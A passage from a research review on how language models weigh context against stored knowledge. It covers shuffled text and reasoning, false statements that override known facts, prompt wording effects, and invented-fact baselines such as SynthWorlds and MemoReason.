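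Finally, the Wikipedia study measured loss, which responds to any change in probability, whereas UCM could easily miss a difference of this size. The Wikipedia result does not contradict the clinical one, but it is a good reason not to assume that names alone can replace a passage in other tasks.

### Lost information or unfamiliar text

A model's score can fall on altered text either because the alteration removed useful information or because the information is still there but in a form that was absent from the model's training data. For example, a model trained on normal sentences might do badly on a list of nouns simply because it wasn't trained on such lists.

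O'Connor and Andreas separate these causes by training a new model on each kind of altered text. Lists of nouns are no longer unfamiliar input for a model trained on them, so any remaining loss should come mostly from missing information.

They then repeated several tests with a model trained only on normal text, so the alterations were new to it at test time. To prepare it for shorter inputs, they had randomly cut off part of its context during training and filled the gap with padding. Shuffling words inside three-word blocks, or shuffling those blocks within a sentence, still did fairly little harm at mid-range. But deleting words by type now did a lot of harm, although the same deletions had removed little usable information when models were trained on them. Much of the harm from deletion therefore came from the input being unfamiliar.

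In an earlier experiment, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020, *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*) also tested a model trained on normal text, shuffling only the first 256 tokens of a 512-token input. The shuffling had almost no effect on the model's predictions more than about 50 tokens after the shuffled part. They concluded that the model may not use word order beyond that distance.

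This seems to conflict with the later study, in which shuffling removed 84% of the long-range benefit, because the two measures have different scales. Subramanian and colleagues measured the change in loss itself, which is small at long distances even without shuffling. If 512 extra tokens improve perplexity by only about 4%, losing 84% of that benefit raises perplexity by about 3%, which could be barely visible on a graph of total loss. In a separate test, they found that a model that could use only the last 64 tokens had a perplexity of 17.88, compared with 16.95 for one that could use 512.

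The models that Yao and colleagues tested had no training on lists of symptoms either, so a large drop on the knowledge-only contexts would have been hard to attribute to missing information rather than unfamiliar input. The small difference they reported is a little easier to interpret, because both would normally make the results worse. Unfamiliarity with lists also cannot fully explain why only the knowledge-random context gave unstable results, since the other two synthetic contexts are lists too.

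Training a new model on each kind of context would not solve the problem for a knowledge probe, because the training could teach the model new medical facts or teach it to copy from lists. The probe would then no longer measure what the original model had stored.

### Replacing names and other words separately

Another way to compare names with prose is to damage each in turn. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledgeable In-Context Tuning*, did this with worked examples placed before a question. They tested GPT-2 models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and OPT models with 2.7 to 6.7 billion on eight text classification tasks and four question-answering tasks. Each question followed eight solved examples, which the researchers changed in one of these ways:

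- They replaced every entity with a random one from a knowledge base.
- They deleted every entity.
- They replaced some of the other words, such as "It" and "have", with random words.
- They replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, or deleted the answers.

Replacing or deleting the entities lowered average accuracy considerably at every model size. Wrong or missing answers also lowered accuracy. Replacing other words made little difference.

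Both kinds of replacement produce odd text that would not have appeared in the models' training data, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain why one did more damage. Replacement also keeps the passage at about its original length, unlike deletion.

But the researchers replaced all of the entities and only some of the other words, whereas a fair test would replace the same number of each. Wang and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge in the examples is crucial. A simpler possible explanation is that changing the names in an example can make its answer wrong. If a news story about a football club is labelled "sports" and the club is replaced with a bank, the example now teaches the model something false about the task. The experiment shows that names mattered in these prompts, but not whether the models were using stored facts about them.

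### Word order at longer distances

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured the effect of word order with a larger model and longer passages than earlier studies. Barenholtz used Llama-3.1-8B to predict 30-token passages from the middle of documents, giving it increasing amounts of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens. He compared the intact text with the same tokens in random order, which preserved the vocabulary and topic.

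The extra benefit of correct order roughly halved each time a token was twice as far back. This pattern was similar in ten collections of text and speech from six language families. Order therefore mattered little for any one distant token, but its effect had not disappeared by the end of the measured range.

Barenholtz also shuffled or reversed the sentences without changing their wording. The harm was mostly limited to the nearest 100 tokens. Beyond that distance, the content of the sentences and the word order within them still helped, but the order of the sentences hardly mattered. Similarly, O'Connor and Andreas had found that shuffling sentences did much less damage than shuffling words.

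In the main test, shuffling a long context also scrambled the words closest to the target. Barenholtz therefore ran another version that shuffled only one band of text and left everything nearer intact. In that version, the effect of word order faded faster with distance. This may help explain why Subramanian and colleagues, who also left the nearer text intact, found so little effect beyond 50 tokens.

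Llama-3.1-8B had no special training on shuffled text, so part of the measured benefit of order may come from the model performing worse on unfamiliar input. Barenholtz ran the same test on sequences of random tokens and found almost no benefit from order. That rules out some errors in the method, but it doesn't rule out an effect of unfamiliarity, because a random sequence is equally unfamiliar before and after shuffling.

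Barenholtz also checked how much the results depended on the particular shuffle by averaging 20 shuffles for each passage and length, instead of the one used in the main analysis. The overall rate of decline stayed the same, but the rates for some collections changed noticeably. For French TED talks, the estimated exponent fell from 1.43 to 1.16 (an exponent of 1 means the benefit halves when the distance doubles). Such noise may also have contributed to the unstable results for the knowledge-random context.

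### Shuffled premises and small words

Changing the order of intact statements can often have little effect, even on questions that depend on logic. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on chains of statements about who is in front of or behind whom. Shuffling the statements without changing their wording altered the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting the statements in full, with the correct answer unchanged, lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and a further 11.2 for GPT-5.

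With Qwen3.5-27B, agreement between the results for the original and reworded questions was 75.2% when only the syntax changed and 60.2% when the rewording used negation. Connecting words can evidently matter a great deal when they determine the relation between two names. A bare list of symptoms omits these words, including the "no" before "heartburn".

### Shuffled reasoning steps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can shuffle or strip this text like any other context. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning that three open models had written and gave each model its own altered text. They made the model answer immediately so that it could not solve the problem from scratch.

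The tests were AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), CodeElo (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science with multiple-choice answers). Shuffling lines kept the text of each line intact, while shuffling words kept only the words. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test and model | Intact | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 0.0 |
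| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| Programming, OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Programming, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| Programming, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| Science, OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 35.9 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| Science, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 47.0 |

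Shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a percentage point in mathematics, but in programming it lowered OLMo's score by 9.6 points and GPT-OSS's by 6.9. Order matters more in a program, where a line in the wrong place can change the result. Chen and colleagues write that the drop is less than half a point in all three subjects, which doesn't match the programming results.

Altered reasoning can also be worse than none. OLMo solved 0.3% of the programming problems when the words of its reasoning were shuffled, compared with 7.6% when it had no reasoning. Losing information could only have lowered the score to 7.6%, so the shuffled text must have misled the model or disrupted its output.

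The researchers also removed the prose. When they masked every letter in GPT-OSS's mathematical reasoning, leaving the numbers and symbols, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 96.0%. This suggests that the prose was useless, but the model could still find the final answer in the text. Further tests masked the answer and removed the original question:

| Reasoning text | Answer visible | Answer masked |
|---|---|---|
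| With the question, letters kept | 91.3% | 73.3% |
| With the question, letters masked | 96.0% | 68.1% |
| Without the question, letters kept | 89.3% | 63.7% |
| Without the question, letters masked | 92.8% | 18.8% |

Masking the letters did no harm when the answer was visible, but it lowered accuracy by 45 points when the answer was masked and the question was missing. Some of this loss came from masking algebraic variables, which are also letters, and the test had only 30 different problems. Even so, it is fairly clear that the words looked unnecessary mainly because the model could get the answer without them.

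The best reason to be cautious about the comparison of real and knowledge-only contexts is probably that both contain the target. Yao and colleagues did not compare them with the target hidden, where the prose might have mattered more.

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) examined how copying makes a model look insensitive to order, testing three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The models kept 68% to 87% of the benefit of the reasoning when Liu shuffled or reversed its steps. Most of the loss occurred because the step with the answer was no longer last. When Liu kept that step at the end and shuffled only the others, Qwen regained 99% of the lost benefit and Llama 93%.

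These two models mostly copied the last number that looked like an answer. When Liu added a new wrong number at the end, they gave it as their answer 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for Gemma on a smaller set of problems. Copying could hide an ability to calculate. Qwen was right 7.6% of the time when correct steps were followed by a wrong final number, but 39.9% of the time when Liu cut the text off before the answer first appeared.

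On a logic test whose answers are letters, so that there is no final number to copy, shuffling preserved only 44% of the benefit for Qwen and 21% for Llama. Larger versions of both models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, copied wrong numbers much less often. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-120B kept its 91.3% accuracy on intact reasoning when they inserted a false answer three times as often as the true one. Copying the last number therefore seems mainly a weakness of small models, although larger ones still do much better when the right answer is visible.

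### The order in which a text mentions facts

Order can affect how a model finds its answers even when shuffling leaves those answers unchanged. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", and asked about one person at a time. He reordered the sentences but kept each one intact, so the facts stayed the same.

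Zhou compared a model's internal state after a question about the first fact with its state after a question about the second. The difference was much the same for lists with entirely different names and foods, but swapping the two sentences nearly reversed its direction. The models therefore seemed to retrieve a fact by its position ("the second fact") rather than by the name in it ("the fact about Bob").

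To test this, Zhou averaged the difference over many lists and added it to the model's state while it answered a question about a new list. With four facts in the list, this made Qwen2.5-7B give the answer for the intended position in 84.1% of cases, although the question still named someone else. The rate was 53.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect.

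The models tracked the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The internal state after a question about Carol was closer to the usual state for a second fact in 96% to 99% of cases. A bare list of names has no sentences to show where one fact ends and the next begins, so deleting the connecting words may change how a model locates information in the context.

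The first fact was also the easiest to retrieve, while those in the middle were harder to tell apart. This could matter for the knowledge-sorted context, which always puts the target first but also furthest from the blank. The benefit of being first and the drawback of being far from the blank could partly cancel out, making sorting appear to have little effect. Zhou tested recent next-word models on facts in full sentences, so it is uncertain whether the older masked models processed lists of symptoms in the same way.

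## Can fluent text alone change the answer?

Irrelevant fluent text can change a model's answer, but the direction of the change varies between models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Pythia 2.8B repeated the false capital in 29% of cases when the question immediately followed the statement, and in 93% when a paragraph about plant cells separated them. The same paragraph made several newer models repeat the false capital less often.

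### A false capital, then a question

The experiment extends one from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). A typical prompt contains the statement "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about what the capital of Poland is. The answer is Warsaw if the model relies on stored knowledge and London if it follows the context. Fouilhé and colleagues paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 47,299 prompts. They also used smaller sets of facts about athletes' sports, books' authors, official languages, and companies' founders and headquarters.

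The models come from four open model families, Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3. The last two are newer and include versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The largest model has 32 billion parameters.

The researchers scored answers in two ways. In the first, the model wrote up to ten tokens and the researchers checked which city appeared. In the second, they compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals and counted the more probable one as the answer. The second method cannot record a third city, so any drop in the false capital's share of answers raises the true capital's share by the same amount. The two methods agreed closely on how often models used memory (a correlation of 0.98) and less closely on how often they followed the context (0.73).

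Larger models relied more on memory overall, as in the 2023 study. That study also found that models use memory more for countries that appear often in their training text. This effect of frequency held in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model with far more training text may store rare facts as firmly as common ones, or that their frequency estimates don't match its training data. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-14B gave the true capital in at most 2.4% of cases for both rare and common countries, which left almost no room for a difference.

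### Following the context or lacking the fact

A model that answers "London" may not have overridden a stored fact, because it may never have stored one. To check, Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement and had each model complete sentences such as "The capital of Poland is". Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85% of capitals and official languages right, so a false capital does compete with a stored one. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% on book authors, so when they repeat a false author, that isn't evidence that context overrides memory.

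A score of zero doesn't prove that the facts are absent. When the researchers compared the right answer with a random wrong one, every model gave the right answer a higher probability at least 50% of the time in every category. They take this as a sign that the weights favour the right answer. But guessing between two options would also give 50%, so models near 50% may have stored very little.

The baseline for capitals also uses an unfinished sentence, whereas the main test asks a question. Because these models are very sensitive to wording, the main test's question without the false statement would have been a better baseline.

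### What each filler did

Fouilhé and colleagues placed up to 1,024 tokens of filler between the false statement and the question. They used four main kinds:

- an AI-written paragraph about plant cells, with no names of countries or capitals
- true statements about the capitals of other countries
- the same kind of statements with the pairings shuffled, so that they are false
- Wikipedia text about a country, with the relevant capital removed

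The Wikipedia text described the country in the question, the country whose capital appears in the false statement, or an unrelated one. The table shows how often Pythia models favoured the false capital over the true one, with no filler and with 128 tokens of two kinds:

| Pythia model | No filler | Biology prose | True statements about capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 93% | 70% |
| 410M | 89% | 90% | 49% |
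| 1B | 84% | 70% | 52% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 95% | 34% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 93% | 41% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 81% | 36% |
| 12B | 51% | 62% | 31% |

The biology prose had its largest effects in the middle of the range. True statements about other capitals moved six of the seven models towards the true answer, all except Pythia 2.8B, which had responded most strongly to prose.

True statements could favour memory because they serve as examples of correct answers. If so, shuffled statements should not have the same effect. Alternatively, any list of capitals might weaken the false statement by adding competing names, in which case shuffling should make little difference. Fouilhé and colleagues plot the results for both lists but give no figures for the difference and do not discuss it, so the comparison does little to show which explanation is right.

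Other work suggests that the truth of surrounding statements can affect a model's answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 and Llama models which continent Greece is in, after either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa". The false sentence raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true sentence raised the probability of "Asia". Neither sentence is about Greece, so the subject cannot explain the difference.

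Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured accuracy on a similar set of facts. Six models averaged 74.1% without context, 55.9% after a true statement about another subject, and 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The true and false statements therefore differ in subject as well as truth. Gemma-2-9B reversed this order before instruction tuning, scoring 7.6% after the true statement and 29.3% after the false one. The instruction-tuned version scored 74.3% and 69.0%.

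The results for Wikipedia text are less clear. The main text of *Memory vs. Context?* reports that models followed the false statement less when given a description of the country in the question, but an appendix reports no apparent influence. Such a description can also leak the answer by implying the capital even after its name is removed. Text about the false capital's country pushed models towards the false answer, but not significantly more than text about an unrelated country.

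Outside the Pythia family, 128 tokens of biology prose had no consistent effect on the share of false answers. The prose raised the share by 16.4 points in Qwen3-Base-4B and by 22.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ministral-3, but lowered it by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the smallest base version of Ministral-3. All the models received plain text without the chat formatting that instruction-trained models normally get, so the instruction-trained models might respond differently in ordinary use.

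Newer models can often ignore neutral prose in other tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares accuracy on reasoning problems placed in the middle and at the end of a long input. With about 8,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia and news text, position changed accuracy by at most four points in five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. With 64,000 tokens of other unanswered problems, accuracy was 22 to 94 points lower in the middle than at the end. Of the wrong answers analyzed for the middle position, 76% matched the answer to one of the filler problems. The tests involve reasoning rather than recall, but they suggest that text resembling the task interferes more than fluent text alone.

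### Fluency or distance

Most of the jump in Pythia 2.8B depended on the prose separating the false statement from the question, so fluent text alone does not explain it. The model gave the false capital in 92.5% of cases when the prose came between the statement and the question, but in 40.7% when Fouilhé and colleagues put the same prose before the statement.

The content of the gap evidently matters as well as its length. Replacing the prose with true statements about capitals kept the gap at about 128 tokens, yet the share of false answers was 41%. Isolating the effect of fluency would have required a filler of the same length that isn't fluent, such as the biology paragraph with its words shuffled. The experiment also used only one paragraph of prose, repeated to fill the longer gaps, so the result may partly reflect that text.

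In a further test, the researchers changed the false statement to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London". Without filler, Pythia 2.8B favoured the city named in the denial over the correct one in 9% of cases. With the biology prose in between, it did so in 64%. For Pythia 1.4B, the share rose from 27% to 83%. The prose made the models' answers depend more on which city the statement mentioned and less on what it meant, so greater trust in the false statement cannot alone explain the prose's effect.

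This resembles what Niu and colleagues call contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give any word in its context a higher probability, even a random one. In their tests, that probability could rise 10 to 100 times, though usually from a very low level. Entrainment would explain why a model still leans toward "London" after a denial, but not why a paragraph about plant cells, which names no cities, should strengthen that leaning.

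### Coherent text that supports a false claim

Relevant text has a more consistent effect. ParaConflict, a dataset that Li, Chen and Tong (2025) introduced in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, contains the same six kinds of fact in three forms. The first has no false claim. The second states one in a single sentence, such as "Lebron James plays the sport of tennis". The third adds a fluent passage about his fame and achievements in tennis. The share of correct answers fell sharply with each step:

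| Model | No false claim | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7% | 11.0% | 0.4% |

The models still stored the facts. Li and colleagues adjusted the output of a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to favour stored answers. This raised accuracy after the false passage to 73.4% for Gemma and 83.0% for Llama 2, close to their scores without a false claim.

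Telling a model to ignore the text worked less well, especially when the text was a passage. The instruction raised Llama 3's accuracy from 11.0% to 70.1% after a single false sentence, but only from 0.4% to 3.7% after a passage.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 31 of their models. The passage raised the share of false answers in every model, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. The largest rise was in Qwen3-Base-8B, from 39% to 97%. The share rose by only one point in two GPT-2 models, but they were already repeating the false claim more than 90% of the time.

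Coherence may not explain this, because the passages also differ from the single sentences in other ways. They repeat the false answer. The LeBron James passage mentions tennis four times, and the France passage mentions Beijing three times. They also add an explicit question before the sentence that the model has to complete.

Repetition alone can have a very large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues wrote the false statement about a capital twice, with no other text, every Pythia model favoured the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases. For Pythia 2.8B, a second copy therefore had roughly the same effect as the biology prose. To show that coherence adds anything, a passage would need to have a larger effect than the same number of bare repetitions.

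Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, provide somewhat better evidence for coherence. They tested models of that time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, with two kinds of false passage. The first kind was a true passage in which they replaced the right answer with another name. One example calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Models often kept their original answer, which the rest of the passage still implied. The second kind was a new passage that ChatGPT wrote to support the false answer. Given only two of these new passages, GPT-4 kept its original answer in 8.9% of cases and ChatGPT in 3.7%.

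*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also attributes such differences to the quality of the false evidence. The problem has persisted despite greater model size and newer training. The paper reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible conflicting claim.

Xie and colleagues also tested fluent passages that supported neither answer. They gave each model one irrelevant passage from a search, along with a question it had already answered consistently. ChatGPT then gave its original answer only 9.8% of the time and said it was uncertain 72.0% of the time. The researchers considered uncertainty correct when no passage supports an answer, so this drop mostly shows that ChatGPT treated the question as being about the passage. Llama 2 7B did worse, choosing an irrelevant answer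 92.4% of the time.

### Full sentences and single words

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares a fluent sentence with its main word alone, which none of the experiments above does. The word alone would be the closest match to a knowledge-only context. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to give a new answer, for example that Michael Jordan plays soccer instead of basketball. After 1,000 such edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers placed a related word, or a short sentence containing it, before each probe. They counted a success only if the output included the new answer and left out the old one.

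| Related to | Example word | Word alone | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (Michael Jordan) | Magic Johnson | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Old answer (basketball) | FIBA | 73.2% | 72.7% |
| New answer (soccer) | football | 88.3% | 88.0% |

Without added text, the success rate was 90.9%. A word related to the old answer lowered it by almost 18 points, and putting that word in a sentence lowered it by only another half point. On average, words and sentences differed by 0.4 points. In a separate test, random sentences interfered less than related ones.

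This result agrees with the report by Yao and colleagues that removing the prose from clinical notes changed little, and it includes figures, which their comparison lacks. However, the sentences had at most 20 words, and a recently edited fact may be easier to disturb than one the model learned in ordinary training. Longer prose did affect Pythia, so the result does not extend to every kind of fluent text.

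### How the question is worded

Changing the question moved some models further than any filler did. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and tried five endings. One was the original question, and the others were unfinished sentences:

- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B favoured the true capital in 0.0% of cases with the question, 71.0% with the plain sentence and 95.0% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% with the question to 95.2% with "Of course". The gap between the best and worst wording was 6.6 to 16.4 points for GPT-2 models and reached 89.8 points for Pythia 12B, so testing with a single wording was no safer for larger models. The researchers do not know which features of the wording cause these differences.

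The effect of the filler also depended on how the prompt ended. With "Poland's capital is", Pythia models seldom gave the false capital when there was no filler, but the biology prose made them much more likely to give it. With "Of course", Pythia models of at least 1.4 billion parameters gave the false capital in at most 20% of cases, even after the prose. A researcher who used only one of these endings could have concluded that unrelated prose matters a great deal or hardly at all.

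Swings this large probably depend on the conflict, which gives the model two competing answers, so a small change can tip it from one to the other. Average scores are steadier in ordinary tests. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks for 13 models and found that overall accuracy usually changed only modestly. Individual answers were less stable, and for some models more than 23% switched between right and wrong. Models often answered at least one version correctly, which also suggests that a single template can miss stored facts.

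*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, lowered accuracy by about 12% to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The reworded options were still wrong, but some had presumably become more probable as text. In such cases, the score reflects language ability as well as knowledge.

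A result from a single template shows how the model responds to that template, and only tests with other templates can show whether it holds for the fact itself. The same limit applies when comparing contexts. If real and stripped clinical notes give similar results when placed before the prompt "nasal polyp has symptoms such as", the notes' prose might still matter with a differently worded prompt.

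## Can invented facts give a baseline without stored knowledge?

Invented facts can show how well a model does by reading alone, but its score on them is not always lower than on real facts. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about real people and places, then asked the same questions with invented names. Without documents, four models scored between 17 and 22 out of 100 with real names and below 2 with invented names. With the documents, all four scored higher with invented names.

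"Synthetic context" has two meanings in this field. Yao and colleagues use it for rearranged lists of real symptoms, so a model may have stored every fact that links them to the disease. Other researchers use it for passages about people, places or events that do not exist. A model cannot have stored a fact that nobody had written down before its training ended. If it answers correctly, it must have found the answer in the passage, worked it out or guessed it from the wording.

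Gu and colleagues subtract the invented score from the real one and call the difference the knowledge advantage gap:

$$\text{KA} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

The gap measures the contribution of stored knowledge only if the two versions are equally hard in every other respect and stored knowledge never hurts performance.

### Building two parallel worlds

*SynthWorlds*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, makes the two versions as similar as possible in four steps:

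1. Take a connected network of facts from Wikidata.
2. Have a language model invent a new name of the same type for every named entity. Related names stay related, so if Vancouver becomes Metronis, the explorer George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. Move all dates 39 years later.
3. Have a model write an encyclopedia page about each entity from the invented facts.
4. Have the model put the real names and dates back, without changing anything else.

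Writing the invented page first stops the model from adding its own facts. For example, it cannot add Vienna to a page about Austria if the facts it receives use a made-up name for Austria.

The result was 6,290 pairs of pages containing about 161,000 facts. Gu and colleagues discarded pairs in which the wording of the two pages differed too much. They also told a model that each invented page described a real entity in disguise, and removed every page whose subject the model could identify. Human checkers compared 798 facts with the finished pages and found no contradictions.

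The page about Mumbai shows how close the two versions are. Both describe a state capital, a metropolis and a megacity, in the same sentences. These details differ:

| Detail | Real version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| City and continent | Mumbai, Asia | Crescendo, Nystoria |
| Settlement began | 1507 | 1546 |
| Earlier ruling state | Kingdom of England, 11 May 1661 to 27 March 1668 | Kytarathia, 11 May 1700 to 27 March 1707 |
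| Later ruling state | British Raj, 28 June 1858 to 14 August 1947 | Lumeria, 28 June 1897 to 14 August 1986 |
| Twin city | Honolulu, since 20 January 1970 | Jaspis, since 20 January 2009 |
| Network | Creative Cities Network, since 2019 | SyncSphere, since 2058 |

Suppose a researcher asks which state Mumbai belonged to in 1663, and which state Crescendo belonged to in 1702. Without the page, a model might have some stored knowledge about Mumbai but could not name Kytarathia, the invented answer for Crescendo. With the page, both questions require finding the period that includes the year. However, the Portuguese did not hand over Mumbai's islands until 1665, so a model with more stored knowledge of history might answer "Portugal" and score lower.

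### The size of the gap

Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 questions that combine two to four facts from different pages. One asks in what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* received a nomination for a certain Hugo Award. To answer it, a model has to identify Harlan Ellison and then find the year. The scores below measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the real score, then the invented one:

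| Model | No documents | One search | Needed documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 | 49.8 / 24.4 | 88.1 / 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 75.4 / 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1 / 1.6 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 66.4 / 76.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.6 / 1.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 | 73.6 / 82.8 |

The scores in the first column are near zero, so the models could not recall or guess the invented answers. The last column shows the reading baseline, which ranges from 77 to 90 points. Subtracting it from the real scores gives a negative gap for every model, though for GPT-5-mini the difference is within the margin of error. Gu and colleagues think that stored facts distracted the models from the real documents.

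The gap of 20 to 25 points after one search is harder to interpret because part of it comes from worse searching. The search system, which itself relied on a language model, found 56% of the needed documents in the real world but only 45% in the invented one. When models could alternate between reasoning and searching, the gap fell to 16.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 8.5 for Gemini.

In a second task, six models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. When they could see only the links, they reached between 29% and 51% of the real targets and between 13% and 20% of the invented ones. Showing them the text of each page narrowed the gap to between 9 and 22 percentage points.

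Stored knowledge helps here because the current page does not describe the pages ahead. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can plan a route to Brussels through a page it has not yet opened. GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one entity it had not yet encountered in 48% of its steps through the real world when it had only the links, and in 35% when it had the page text. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much of the necessary information is missing from the input.

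### A test with the opposite result

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) also supplied the documents, but all nine models they tested did significantly worse on reasoning questions about invented facts than about real ones. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions for each and made ten invented versions of each. Unlike Gu and colleagues, they replaced ordinary numbers as well as names and dates. Fifteen annotators checked the questions and the rules, one of which required the numbers of injured and dead to add up to the stated total.

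GPT-OSS-20B took part in both studies. It scored 10.3 points higher on the invented version in *SynthWorlds* and 7.0 points lower in *MemoReason*, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. Several differences could explain this:

- **Familiar text.** The real documents in *MemoReason* come from Wikipedia, so models have probably processed the same sentences in training. Gu and colleagues' real pages were new.
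- **Scoring.** Counting shared words penalises a model for using another correct name, which real people often have and invented ones do not. Tighidet and colleagues used a second model to accept equivalent answers.
- **Ambiguity.** One real question in *SynthWorlds* refers to "the winner of Matteucci Medal", meaning Philipp Lenard. A model that knows of other winners could follow the wrong one.

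Familiar text seems the most likely cause of the drop in *MemoReason*, but neither study tests it separately. Simple recall does not explain the drop well, because models that got an invented question wrong rarely gave the answer to the corresponding real question.

### Planting invented facts in the training data

Invented facts can also show what a model has stored if researchers add them to its training data, because the researchers then know when and how often each fact appeared. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) used this method with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. The team resumed training from saved versions of the models and inserted passages written by GPT-4, either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps.

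Three kinds of cloze probe tested what the model had learned from each passage. Some repeated a sentence from the passage word for word, some paraphrased one, and others required the model to combine several sentences. For example, one passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, and the model had to complete a sentence about political reform there with "Zorgon's leadership".

Chang and colleagues recorded the log probability of the right answer, $\ell$, throughout training. They then calculated how much of the gain a model retained:

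$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{later}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

If the log probability rose from −9 to −5 and later fell to −8 (invented values), the model would have kept a quarter of the gain. The starting value is a baseline for language ability, because even a model that has never been trained on text about Zorgon may give the word "leadership" some probability after "political reform under". Subtracting the starting value removes that contribution.

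The log probability jumped after each insertion and then declined. The gains were largest for probes that repeated an inserted sentence and smallest for probes that combined several. Inserting identical passages produced larger gains than inserting paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, so the two methods ended with similar results.

A rising score can still reflect something other than the planted fact. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. Some results suggest that the models learned what the invented documents were generally like as well as the individual facts. To check whether the answers could be guessed, the researchers gave GPT-4o each question with and without its document. For the multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that GPT-4o could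 not answer without the document.

A model may answer a question about a planted fact correctly only because the words appeared together in training. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B on statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The model then answered every simple question correctly, but only 38.8% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. It also gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". Training on texts that stated the facts indirectly raised the score on combined questions to 92.5%. A simple cloze probe can therefore overstate what a model has learned, even when researchers know which texts it learned from.

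### Removing real facts

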